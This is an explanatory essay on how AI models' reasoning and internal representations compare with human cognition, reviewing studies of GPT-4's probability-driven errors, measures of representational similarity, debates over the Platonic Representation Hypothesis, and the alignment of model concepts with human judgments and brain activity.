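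Bayes' rule can explain these errors. Suppose that "own" is 10,000 times as likely as "owl" at a given point in a sentence. With an unreliable decoder, the coded letters might be only 100 times as probable if the word is "owl". Combining the two ratios leaves "own" ahead by 100 to 1. If the decoder were reliable enough to raise the second ratio to a million, "owl" would be ahead by 100 to 1. A model that has learned a task badly has to rely on its prior, which for GPT-4 reflected how often people write things. When the cipher shifted letters by 10 places, which is rare on the internet, GPT-4 sometimes produced a famous quotation unrelated to the message, such as the start of Hamlet's soliloquy.

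The same explanation fits GPT-4's counting errors. It was far more accurate on lists of 30 letters than on lists of 29. McCoy and colleagues gave the models lists of 1 to 100 letters or words, with 30 lists of each length. Longer lists are harder to count, but large numbers are also rarer in writing, so either length or rarity could explain the errors. GPT-4's accuracy followed how common a number was more closely than how large it was. For letters, the rank correlations were 0.88 and 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement.

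To separate the two explanations more clearly, they picked out numbers that appear in web text at least twice as often as any of the four nearest numbers, and compared the models' accuracy on these with their accuracy on the neighbours. The numbers in both groups had the same average size, so size could not explain a difference in accuracy. The models still did much better on the common numbers.

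People also favor round numbers when they estimate. Someone who glances at a crowd will say it has about 30 people rather than 29, which is presumably one reason 30 is so common in writing. But she would not round if asked to count them, whereas GPT-4 still tended toward the round number with the whole list in its input.

Language models also process text as tokens, a constraint that people don't share. A model may receive a long word as two or three tokens, so its spelling is not explicit in the input. Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) remark in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* that models that do well on tasks people find complex had difficulty counting the letters in a word. A model can also take only a limited amount of text into account at once. This resembles the limit on human working memory, but the text can be far longer than the handful of items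 a person can keep in mind.

These traces were weaker in a newer system but still present. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an OpenAI model that writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers. On ciphers, it decoded 92% of the most probable sentences and 47% of the least probable. They did not repeat the counting test. Neither study can show whether the models of 2026 still make these errors, and the Bayesian explanation suggests that short lists would be a poor test, because a model that has learned to count well should fail only on lists long enough to make it unsure. If the model can run a program to count the items, it doesn't need to rely on its own predictions.

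### When right answers hide a different method

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell regards AI as an "alien intelligence" that works by non-human mechanisms, according to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). She argues that researchers lack adequate ways to measure machine cognition, and proposes adapting the methods psychologists use with babies and animals. One warning from animal research is Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up small movements from people who knew the answer. He failed when nobody in sight knew it.

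The test that exposed Hans separated two methods that usually give the same result. *Embers of Autoregression* includes a similar example for arithmetic. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. A person who could calculate the first answer could calculate the second the same way, so GPT-4's success with the familiar formula didn't show that it had a general method for such formulas.

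High accuracy can hide a difference in how a model handles common and rare tasks. o1-preview was 100% accurate at forming acronyms from the first letters of a list of words, and 99.9% accurate with the second letters, the rarer task. But it used far more tokens on the second-letter version. It sorted lists equally well in alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order until McCoy and colleagues made the task harder by choosing only words that start with "i". Then it did substantially better in alphabetical order.

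People also find practised tasks easier. Most would take longer to recite the alphabet backwards than forwards, for example, so these results alone don't prove that the model works in an alien way. But the tasks a language model has practised differ from a person's, because its practice comes from what people have written rather than from what it has done. Shifting letters by 13 places is over a hundred times more common on the internet than shifting them by 12, so GPT-4 did better at it, but someone with a pencil would notice little difference.

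### Play without visible subgoals

Griffiths uses Go as an example of a task in which machines don't need the human habit of setting intermediate goals. A human player might try to secure a corner or cut off a group of stones. Expert players found some moves by AI systems alien because they couldn't identify any such goal behind them. Griffiths explains that the system chooses a move because it is likely to bring a small advantage many steps later, whether or not it serves a goal along the way.

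The Rubik's cube is an extreme example. People solve it in stages, but a machine doesn't need stages if it can look up the shortest solution in an enormous table. These solutions have little structure that a person could learn.

The Go evidence is weaker than the cube example because it consists of players' comments, reported in 2017, and a player who sees no subgoal may have failed to recognise one. The program could be working towards an important arrangement of stones that no human has named. To find out, researchers would have to look for such subgoals in the program's activations and test whether changing them alters its moves. The comments are also not enough to establish how current Go programs play, and they are even weaker evidence of how language models plan.

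### Reasons to expect similar reasoning anyway

Language models learn from text by people who had all three human limits. A recipe divides a dinner into stages because the cook has only two hands. A model that learns to predict recipes will also write in stages, even though it doesn't have to cook. The same goes for proofs, travel directions and advice on solving a Rubik's cube. If human text is full of subgoals and explanations, a model could acquire the habit of using them without needing them.

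This is a serious objection to applying Griffiths's argument to language models. It is weaker for a system such as AlphaGo Zero, a later Go program that learned by playing against itself. Even a language model learns from what people wrote down, which does not always reflect how they thought. A model can produce a recipe in stages without having planned it in stages, and separate evidence is needed to tell whether its account of its own reasoning is faithful.

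GPT-4's counting errors show that learning from human text can also make a machine less like a person. The model apparently picked up the human preference for round numbers and applied it where people would not. The resemblance that comes from text is probably strongest in tasks where people write down each step, as in school algebra, and weakest where they act without describing what they do. Training that rewards correct answers, as o1's did, could weaken it further, because a step can lead to the right answer even if a person would not take it.

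Another objection is that hard problems may have few good solutions. Any reliable way of counting must register each item once and keep track of the total, so a machine that counts reliably will have at least that in common with a child who does. The claim that capable AI models converge on similar representations relies partly on this idea. If the idea is right, differences in limits should matter less as systems improve, because the problem itself determines the solution.

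The better a solution has to be, the fewer ways there are to reach it. Far fewer routes solve a scrambled Rubik's cube in 20 moves than in 50, so solvers who insist on the shortest route have little choice, while those who accept 50 moves can use quite different methods. But finding the shortest route takes more computation than people can manage. The objection that a shared problem leads to shared methods therefore applies best to systems with similar resources. It gives no reason to think that a person and a much faster machine will make the same compromise between the length of a solution and the computation needed to find it.

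Fu and colleagues found limited overlap in the questions that models with comparable overall scores answered correctly. The internal states of two models from the same family were also far apart before conversion. These were small models that made many mistakes, so the findings are weak evidence about systems near the best possible performance. But they do show that similar training and similar scores aren't enough to produce the same solutions.

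### Whether machines must be worse at something

In his 2020 paper, Griffiths describes human problems as a subset of the problems that machines might face, namely those where data, computation and communication are all scarce. A machine that could handle the whole range would handle the human part as well. So even if different limits favour different methods, his argument doesn't establish that AI will always be better than people in some ways and worse in others.

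Griffiths gives the example of a space probe that has to act on its own with little power and a slow, delayed link to Earth. He expects such a machine to need some of the same abilities as a person. By the same reasoning, the kind of intelligence he calls uniquely human would stop being unique if someone built a machine that faced all the human limits at once. He doubts that many people will, because it is hard to build a machine that is autonomous, quick enough to act in real time and able to do many different things, and engineers can usually get a task done without combining all three.

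Engineers can make a machine practise under human limits, for instance by using metalearning to prepare it for tasks with only a few examples each, but they can't give a person a thousand lifetimes of practice. A single machine might not do well with both plentiful and scarce data, since habits suited to one may be a handicap with the other. But a machine that considered the resources each computation would use could search exhaustively when it had time and plan by subgoals when it didn't.

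Today's machines have weaknesses that people lack. These come from how engineers built and trained the models, and the tests on GPT-4 trace some of them to next-word prediction. The smaller effects in o1-preview suggest that different training can reduce them. McCoy and colleagues also propose adding components that don't rely on probability, such as modules that execute code. It is therefore reasonable to expect uneven strengths in systems built mainly to predict text, but the argument from human limits gives no reason to think that the unevenness will last.

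## How similarity between representations is measured, and whether AI models converge

If hard problems have few good solutions, AI models should represent the world more similarly as they get better at solving them. To test this, researchers need a way to compare the activations of two networks. They have several methods, which sometimes give conflicting results, and much of the current dispute about convergence is over which to trust.

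### Comparing relations instead of coordinates

Giving two networks the same input and comparing the resulting lists of numbers position by position is not a reliable way to measure similarity, because the positions are arbitrary. As Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) explain in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, an engineer could transform a layer's activations and adjust the next layer's weights to compensate, without changing the network's output. Two networks that started from different random weights have no reason to use the twelfth number for the same thing. Their layers may also differ in size, with 768 numbers in one and 4,096 in the other.

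Comparing the relations between items avoids this problem, because those relations can stay the same when every coordinate changes, as in Patel and Pavlick's rotated colour chart. Kornblith and colleagues therefore measure how similar every pair of items is within each network, then compare the results between the two networks. *Representational alignment* is the degree to which two systems represent the same items as related in the same way.

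A measure can also miss too many differences between representations. Some measures give the same score after any reversible linear change, even one that stretches some directions more than others. Kornblith and colleagues prove that such a measure generally can't be used to distinguish one network from another if the layer has at least as many units as there are items.

Suppose system A places three animals on a line, with the whale at 0, the cow at 1 and the shark at 5. This would suit a system that has to tell mammals from fish. System B places the whale at 0, the shark at 1 and the cow at 5, which would suit one that has to tell sea animals from land animals.

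In *representational similarity analysis* (RSA), a method from neuroscience, researchers list the distances between all pairs of items in each system and correlate the two lists. For whale–cow, whale–shark and cow–shark, the distances are (1, 5, 4) in A and (5, 1, 4) in B, which gives a correlation of about −0.85. Many researchers correlate the ranks of the distances instead. This gives −1 for A and B, because the order of the pairs from closest to farthest in A is reversed in B. Rotating A changes every coordinate but none of the distances, so the rotated copy has a correlation of 1 with A.

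*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) compares similarities instead of distances. It first shifts each system so that the average position is zero, which puts the whale, cow and shark at −2, −1 and 3 in A and at −2, 3 and −1 in B. The similarity of two items is the product of their positions or, in more dimensions, the sum of the products along each dimension. The whale and the cow therefore have a similarity of 2 in A and −6 in B. If K and L are the complete tables of similarities in the two systems,

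CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

For A and B this is 4/196, or about 0.02.

*Mutual nearest neighbours* is a simpler measure. For each item, it takes the k nearest items in each system and calculates what fraction of them the two systems share, then averages over all n items:

mKNN = (1/n) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k,

where N_A(i) is the set of the k items nearest to item i in A. With k = 1, the whale's nearest neighbour is the cow in A and the shark in B. The other two animals also have different neighbours, so the score is 0.

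| Measure | What it ignores | A and B | A and rotated A |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA on distances | Coordinates and overall scale | −0.85 | 1 |
| RSA on ranks | Also how much one distance exceeds another | −1 | 1 |
| CKA | Coordinates and overall scale | 0.02 | 1 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours (k = 1) | All distances, and any item that is not a nearest neighbour | 0 | 1 |

If the shark in A moved from 5 to 100, the new arrangement would still match the old one perfectly on neighbours and ranks, but CKA would fall to 0.97. The neighbour score also depends on k. With k = 2, any two arrangements of three animals score 1, because each animal's two nearest neighbours are always the other two animals.

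### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, claim that neural networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world only by the shadows it casts on a wall. On this view, photographs and sentences are different shadows of the same events, and a network that models either well enough has to model those events too.

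To test this, they sorted 78 vision models by their performance on a range of standard tasks. Each image's nearest neighbours were more similar across the stronger models than across the weaker ones. They then took captioned images from Wikipedia, gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models, and checked whether images that were close together in a vision model had captions that were close together in a language model. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its neighbours matched those in the vision models. Language models that matched a vision model more closely also did better on questions about common sense and mathematics.

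Huh and colleagues also cite stitching experiments. Merullo and colleagues connected a vision model to a language model with a single linear map, and the combination could caption images and answer questions about them. Lenc and Vedaldi found that the early layers of vision models were more interchangeable than the later ones.

One proposed cause of convergence is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. In the example of the three animals, a system that has to separate mammals from fish with a single cut across the line must put the shark at one end, but it can put either the whale or the cow in the middle. A system that has to separate land animals from sea animals must put the cow at one end. A system that has to do both must put the whale in the middle, and can choose only which way round the line runs. Another proposed cause is that larger networks have more capacity.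 Two small networks may be unable to represent the best solution and settle on different approximations, whereas two large ones can both reach it. Huh and colleagues also suggest that regularisation, the pressures in training that favour some solutions over others, plays a role.

The hypothesis is that good models come to resemble one another, and that they come to share an accurate statistical model of the world. The experiments test only the first claim, and they support it mainly when similarity is measured by how far models agree on which items are nearest neighbours. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) point out in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that Huh and colleagues reported only "a very weak trend" when they used CKA.

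### Similarity by chance

Larger models are usually wider and deeper, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that width and depth can each raise similarity scores even when two models have nothing in common.

Width affects CKA because random points in a space with many dimensions are all about equally far apart. Two unrelated systems can therefore have nearly the same pattern of distances between items, which raises their CKA. For random activations with d numbers for each of n items, the expected CKA is roughly d/(n + d). With eight times as many numbers per item as there are items, two unrelated systems would score about 0.89. For mutual nearest neighbours, the chance level is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours compared, and it doesn't depend on width. With 10 neighbours among 1,024 items, it is just under 1%.

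Researchers often don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every pair and report the highest similarity score. This tends to inflate scores for deeper models, because the more pairs there are, the higher the best score is likely to be by chance. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, while two with 48 layers each have 2,304.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They keep one model's items in order and shuffle the other's, so that a photograph of a lighthouse might go with a caption about a football match. Any similarity that remains is due to chance. They repeat this many times to find a threshold c that shuffled scores exceed only about 5% of the time, then rescale the real score s:

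calibrated score = max((s − c) / (1 − c), 0).

If the reported score is the highest over all pairs of layers, they also take the highest score over all pairs in each shuffle. Suppose a small model scores 0.40 against a threshold of 0.20, and a large one scores 0.50 against a threshold of 0.40. After calibration, the small model scores 0.25 and the large one about 0.17, so the apparent gain from size disappears.

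They applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 images with captions. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that responds mainly to nearby items showed no alignment after calibration, which suggests that items have similar neighbours in both models but that the distances between them differ. The same pattern appeared when they compared language models with large enough video models.

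They therefore propose the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*, which says that models converge on shared neighbourhoods. It is weaker than the Platonic claim, since models that agree on all distances must also agree on neighbours, but not vice versa. The evidence for it is stronger because the trend survives the correction. However, 0.45 is still above zero, and the result depends on choices made in the correction.

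### Whether the correction removes too much

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, object to calibrating the highest score over all layers, because the chance level of CKA varies between layers, depending on how many dimensions the activations effectively use. In the example above, the large model's best real match of 0.50 might come from a layer where shuffled scores rarely exceed 0.20, while the threshold of 0.40 comes from a different layer. Calibrated against its own layer, the match would score 0.375, more than the small model's 0.25. Mutual nearest neighbours doesn't have this problem, because its chance level is the same in every layer.

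They measured how closely CKA followed size within four families of language models, before and after calibrating the highest score:

| Family | Size (number of weights) | Trend before | Trend after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

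The trend persisted only in Pythia, where the raw scores grew faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues instead fixed the layer in advance, in the middle or at the end of the model, calibration did not reverse the trend in any family. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

That conclusion is fair, but the reply doesn't establish that global convergence is real. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, and three models fall into any given order by chance one time in six. Shi and colleagues also predicted that the LLaMA-1 trend would survive if they calibrated each pair of layers before taking the highest score, but it reversed.

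Another of their results is a problem for both hypotheses. Huh and colleagues limited extreme activation values before comparing models. When Shi and colleagues skipped this step for BLOOMZ at middle depth, the trend in CKA changed from 0.70 to −1.00 and the trend in shared neighbours from 0.84 to −0.92. At least in this family, even the evidence for shared neighbourhoods depends on limiting extreme values.

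Agreement is also modest. In another test, Shi and colleagues compared the 10 nearest neighbours in 15 pairs of a vision model and a language model. The typical pair shared about 9% of them with 256 images, and less than 1% with 16,384. Koepke and colleagues had found a similar drop and concluded that models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the drop to the number of images. Among 256 photographs, the ten nearest to a beagle may be assorted dogs, but among 16,384 they may all be beagles, and telling which are closest takes much finer distinctions. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of images, agreement stayed roughly stable. With 10 neighbours, the agreement expected by chance fell even faster than the models' agreement, from about 4% to 0.06%, so the models went from roughly twice the chance level to fourteen times.

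### Which items are related, and how far apart they are

Neighbours are local and don't depend on exact distances, while CKA is global and does. To separate these two differences, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses a global measure that doesn't depend on exact distances. It connects all the items in each model by the shortest possible network of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counts how many links the two models share. In system A the tree links whale to cow and cow to shark. In B it links whale to shark and cow to shark, so the two systems share one link out of two, cow to shark.

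After calibration, more capable models generally shared more links, just as they shared more neighbours. You and colleagues then gave each shared link or neighbour less weight if the two models disagreed about its length. On their tolerant setting, a link twice as long in one model as in the other has a weight of 0.5. On a setting a hundred times stricter, a mismatch of just 1% reduces the weight to about 0.37. Stricter settings weakened alignment and flattened the trend for both neighbours and trees. They conclude that models converge on which items are related, even at the global scale, but much less on distances.

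Minimum spanning trees are weaker evidence of convergence at the global scale than they appear, because they always include the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared, so the trees mostly repeat the evidence about neighbours. The other links, which join separate clusters, matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs of models, but there is no established trend with model size.

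Bangachev and colleagues suggest why models might agree on neighbours but not on distances. They describe an item's representation as the sum of its attributes plus noise. Two models may encode the same attributes but weight them differently. A whale and a dolphin share so many attributes that they should be close under almost any weighting. A whale shares fewer with a cow or a shark, so whether the cow or the shark is closer depends on how much weight a model gives to being a mammal relative to living in the sea. As evidence for the noise, they found that language models and text-embedding models agree more about common English words, which appear more often in training data, than about rare ones.

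Differences in distance could also be trivial if one model stretched long distances more than the other. Shi and colleagues tested this in 136 pairs, each made up of a vision model and a language model. Allowing the two sets of distances to be related by any rising curve, instead of a straight line, explained almost none of the remaining difference, so the models differ in which distances are longer, not just in scale.

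### Similarity before any learning

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared the representations of 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems, then repeated the comparison on untrained versions with random weights. The representations of the untrained networks were more similar to one another than those of the trained networks, with an average CKA of 0.864 versus 0.612 and neighbour overlap of 0.592 versus 0.435.

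Usama and Chang did not calibrate CKA by shuffling, so width may account for part of the 0.864. Width can't account for the neighbour result, since chance overlap with 5 neighbours among 800 problems is below 1%. More likely, networks with similar designs process a text in similar ways even with random weights, so texts that are similar at the input stay close together. Training then leads each network to make its own distinctions.

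A high score between two language models is therefore not by itself evidence that they learned the same thing. But the same effect doesn't explain the agreement between vision and language models, because an untrained vision model and an untrained language model receive quite different inputs, and nothing in their design would lead them to match a photograph of a harbour with a sentence about one.

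Usama and Chang also found that the trained models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). If models converge because they represent reality correctly, they should be more alike on the problems they get right. This was the case in mathematics, where similarity was 0.89 on easy problems and 0.76 on hard ones, perhaps because arithmetic allows fewer correct methods. Similarity was also much higher in the layers before the answer could be detected in the activations (0.875) than in the layers after it (0.274). The models seem to process a question in similar ways and then compute their answers differently.

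Architecture also affects similarity after training. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict what happens next in five simulated environments, such as a maze and a task with a rope. The networks had the same design but received their images through different vision models, which stayed fixed. The networks whose vision models were transformers, the design behind most language models, mostly grew more alike as they trained. The one that used ResNet, an older convolutional design, remained the least similar throughout. It was also worse at most of the tasks, which could explain the difference, but in the maze it succeeded 76% of the time, slightly more often than three of the transformer-based systems, and was still the least similar.

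### What convergence would show about the world

If models with different architectures and training data consistently placed the same items close together in their representations, this would be good evidence that the pattern comes from something the models have in common, and not from accidents of training. A translation method could also use the shared geometry to map one model's activations onto another's. Researchers would still need to test separately whether people arrange the same items in the same way.

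Models' representations may be similar because of shared training data rather than the world itself. Many language models learn from overlapping collections of text. If every book in those collections classed whales as fish, the models would probably all place whales near sharks, and they would all be wrong. A vision model and a language model could also match because both learned what people find worth recording, since people choose which photographs to take and what to mention in the captions.

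Different sources of data may also carry different information. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that touch could convey the shapes of objects but not their colours, so a model that learned only from touch could never fully match one that learned from photographs. In their view, models trained on different kinds of data can fully converge only on the information that those kinds of data share.

Landau and Keren suggest a more modest reading of the Platonic hypothesis, in which models converge on the statistical structure that generates their observations. Shared neighbourhoods would support this reading if they came from training rather than architecture. To support the stronger claim, researchers would need to compare models that share neither data nor design, and show that their common structure helps them succeed at tasks they would fail with a wrong picture of the world.

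## How closely machine concepts match human concepts

AI models could agree with one another and still organise the world differently from people. To find out whether they do, researchers need to know how people organise it, and they usually infer this from people's judgments about which things are alike.

### Inferring concepts from choices

In the *odd-one-out task*, a person sees three items and picks the one that doesn't belong. If she sees a robin, a sparrow and a penguin and picks the penguin, she has treated the robin and the sparrow as the most similar pair. The task avoids a problem with rating scales, where one person's 7 out of 10 may be another's 5.

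People often disagree about the answer, so researchers model each choice as a probability. The more similar two items are, the more likely a person is to pick the third. If S(a, b) is the similarity of items a and b, the pair has a strength of

w(a, b) = exp(S(a, b)/T),

where T, the temperature, sets how random the choices are. The probability that c is the odd one out is the strength of the remaining pair divided by the total for all three pairs:

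P(c) = w(a, b) / [w(a, b) + w(b, c) + w(c, a)].

Suppose the similarity is 2 for robin and sparrow, 1 for sparrow and penguin, and 0 for robin and penguin. If T is 1, the three strengths are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so a person picks the penguin with probability 0.67, the robin with 0.24 and the sparrow with 0.09. If T is 2, the probabilities are closer together, at 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19.

Researchers infer a representation of human concepts from the choices people make. They give each item a position and adjust the positions until those choices are as probable as possible. They can then compare the resulting embedding with a model's.

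Much of this work uses THINGS, a set of photographs of 1,854 objects. 12,340 people made 4.7 million choices about which of three objects was the odd one out. These choices cover less than half a percent of the roughly 1.06 billion possible triplets, and an embedding fitted to them has to predict the rest. Avitan and Golan (2025) note in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* that different people agree on the same triplet only about two-thirds of the time, which limits how well any model can predict individual choices. The embedding also combines choices from thousands of people, so it may not describe any one of them well.

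### Reshaping vision models with human judgments

Vision models capture fine distinctions, such as between dog breeds, more reliably than broad ones, such as between animals and plants. One model placed lizards near some plants and fruits because the photographs had similar textures, colours or backgrounds. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) used human judgments to correct this.

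The THINGS judgments cover too few images to retrain a large model directly, so the researchers first made a "teacher" model. They took a model trained to match images with captions and fitted a linear map to its activations, so that similarities between the mapped activations would predict people's choices and how much people disagreed. This raised the model's accuracy on THINGS from 44% to 62%, close to the limit of about 67% set by human disagreement. The researchers then used the teacher to predict human judgments for 10 million triplets drawn from more than a million photographs. They trained other vision models to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, with a penalty for changing their original weights too much.

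They tested the results on new judgments from 473 people, using triplets at three levels of abstraction. Accuracy here means how often a model made the same choice as most people:

| Images in the triplet | Models before | Models after | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| From three different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| All from one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

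The 36% is barely better than guessing, and it came from a model trained to label photographs. That training rewards a model for telling lizards from lemons, but not for placing dogs closer to lizards than to lemons.

After the change, models matched the majority on broad distinctions more often than individual people did. A model can do this without grasping human concepts better than people do. If 70% of people pick the same image, a randomly chosen person agrees with the majority 70% of the time, while a model that always picks that image agrees every time.

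The models' uncertainty also became more like people's. On broad distinctions, its correlation with how long people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

The reshaped models often did better on other tasks. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested four models on ten sets of images, giving each model one labelled example per category. Accuracy improved in 32 of the 40 cases. The models also did better when the test images came from different subgroups than the training images, and their accuracy on photographs that vision models usually misclassify rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. Human judgments apparently contain information about categories that is useful for more than imitating people.

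These results are good evidence that the networks could represent broad human categories but that their usual training did little to encourage this. They don't show that more human-like representations are always better. Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that human judgments contain mistakes and contradictions and may vary between cultures, so a model that matched them perfectly would share these faults.

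### What else makes models more human-like

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, looked for the features of language models that predict similarity to people. They asked 77 models which of two concepts was more similar to a third, with all three drawn from a set of 128, such as "lion" and "banjo". Placing n concepts in d dimensions takes about n × d × log₂ n answers, or 26,880 for 128 concepts in 30 dimensions, so they collected 35,000 from each model. They built an embedding from each model's answers, rotated and scaled it to fit the human one, and measured how much of the variation in the human embedding it explained.

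Models with instruction tuning (further training on following requests) were significantly more similar to people than models without it. Neither the number of weights nor training on images as well as text had much influence. The paper is less clear about architecture, because its abstract and main regression results emphasise different features.

Instruction tuning may help partly by making a model better at taking the test. A model trained only to continue text may not treat the prompt as a question to answer, in which case its embedding would look less human even if its activations contained the relevant similarities.

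In *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026) tested whether learning to learn, which Griffiths suggested could give a learner a good inductive bias, makes representations more human-like. They created thousands of small tasks, such as telling images of kitchen objects from other images. In each task, a network had to work out a hidden rule from a few examples. It predicted whether each image in a series fitted the rule, and received the right answer before the next prediction.

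The network received images as activations from a vision model with fixed weights, and it could change those activations only by a linear map. Demircan and colleagues then tested the mapped activations alone. With all four vision models they tried, the mapped activations were better than the originals at predicting both human odd-one-out choices and the choices people made while learning a hidden category from feedback. When people had to learn which objects earned rewards, the mapping clearly improved predictions with only two of the four models.

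They also trained a network on the same tasks without making it work out the rules. It had a separate output for each task and could learn each one permanently. This network was less human-like in most comparisons, so the need to learn new tasks quickly seems to matter as well as the variety of tasks.

The training used no human similarity judgments, but the tasks still reflected human concepts. Demircan and colleagues created them by applying a sparse autoencoder to CLIP, a model trained on captioned images. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. Tasks based on textures and object parts worked less well than tasks based on concepts such as small animals. Learning to learn therefore seems to help most when the concepts being learned already resemble human categories.

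### How context changes similarity

A fixed embedding gives each pair of items a single similarity score, but people's judgments of similarity depend on context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of images of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model without context picked the dog as the odd one out, since the other two images show vehicles. When the context was a picture of a deer, people picked the canoe, because the other two images contain animals.

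Born and colleagues let the context change how much each feature counts. In their model, the similarity of items i and j in context c is

s(i, j | c) = xᵢᵀ A(c) xⱼ,

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the items' embeddings and A(c) is a table of weights calculated from the context image. Imagine embeddings with only two features, animal and vehicle, so that the dog is (1, 0), the canoe (0, 1) and the horse-cart (1, 1). If animals have a weight of 1 and vehicles 1.5, the cart is more similar to the canoe (1.5) than to the dog (1), and the dog is the odd one out. If the deer changes the weights to 2 and 0.5, the cart is more similar to the dog, and the canoe is the odd one out.

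Adding context improved accuracy by up to 15%. It helped even the models that Muttenthaler and colleagues had already reshaped, so those models were still missing something about human similarity. However, the people in this dataset saw a central image and chose the two most similar to it from eight others. Born and colleagues treated an unchosen image as the odd one out of three, though people never compared the three with one another. The improvement could therefore partly reflect how similar each image was to the central one, rather than a change in how people related the three.

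### Compression against detail

People see some members of a category as more typical than others. Most people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether more than 40 language models have the same categories and the same typical members as people. The tests used human judgments about 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic 1970s psychology studies.

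The models' categories matched human categories fairly well. Shani and colleagues sorted each model's embeddings into as many clusters as there were human categories. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored about 0.55 on average at their best layers. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million weights, scored 0.60, at least as high as some models a hundred times its size.

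Models matched human judgments of typicality much less well. If a model represents robins as more typical birds than penguins, its embedding of "bird" should be closer to "robin" than to "penguin". The correlation between this closeness and human typicality ratings was below 0.2 for most models, and 0.38 for BERT. These figures come from the input layer, before a model has used any context, but the correlations were generally even lower in the layers that best separated the categories. They measure how models arrange words internally, so a model might still give human-like answers if asked which birds are typical.

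Shani and colleagues then asked how people and models trade compression against detail. Large categories are simple but group together items that differ, while small categories preserve differences at the cost of more categories. They scored each grouping by

L = I(X; C) + βD,

where I(X; C) is how much knowing an item's category reduces uncertainty about which item it is, D is the average squared distance of items from the centre of their category, and β sets how much distance matters. For eight animals in two groups of four, the first term is log₂ 8 − log₂ 4 = 1 bit. For four pairs it is 2 bits, but the animals in each pair can be closer together, which lowers D. A lower total means a more efficient grouping.

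The models' clusters had lower totals than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people accept less efficient categories because the extra detail helps them reason flexibly.

This comparison favours the models because D measures distances in a model's own embedding space, and the clustering method chooses groups that keep those distances small. Human categories based on other similarities could score badly even if people cared just as much about efficiency. The result does show that human categories differ from the groups that best fit the model's distances. To show that people trade efficiency for flexibility, researchers would need to measure both in a human embedding and test whether the less efficient categories help people reason.

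### Similarity to brain activity

Brain recordings offer a comparison that doesn't depend on what people say or choose. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 studies that compared models with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow as the brain works. In 22 of them, researchers gave people and a model the same material, such as a story. They then fitted a linear map that predicted the brain's responses from the model's activations, and used the correlation between predicted and actual responses as a "brain score". (Decoding text from a brain uses a map in the other direction.)

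Several studies found that larger models predict brain activity better. In a study by Antonello and colleagues, each doubling of model size raised the prediction score by about the same amount. But larger models also produce longer lists of activations, which give the linear map more inputs for predicting brain activity. When Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same design and size, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed.

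Other results suggest that models and brains represent language in partly similar ways. Merlin and Toneva found that some similarity between models and the brain's language regions remained after they accounted for individual words and for how well the model predicted the next word. Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words, an amount a person might take in by age 20, predicted brain activity nearly as well as models trained on billions. Evidence is mixed on whether instruction tuning makes models more similar to brains. One study of 25 models found that it increased similarity by 6% on average, while another found no significant benefit after controlling for model size.

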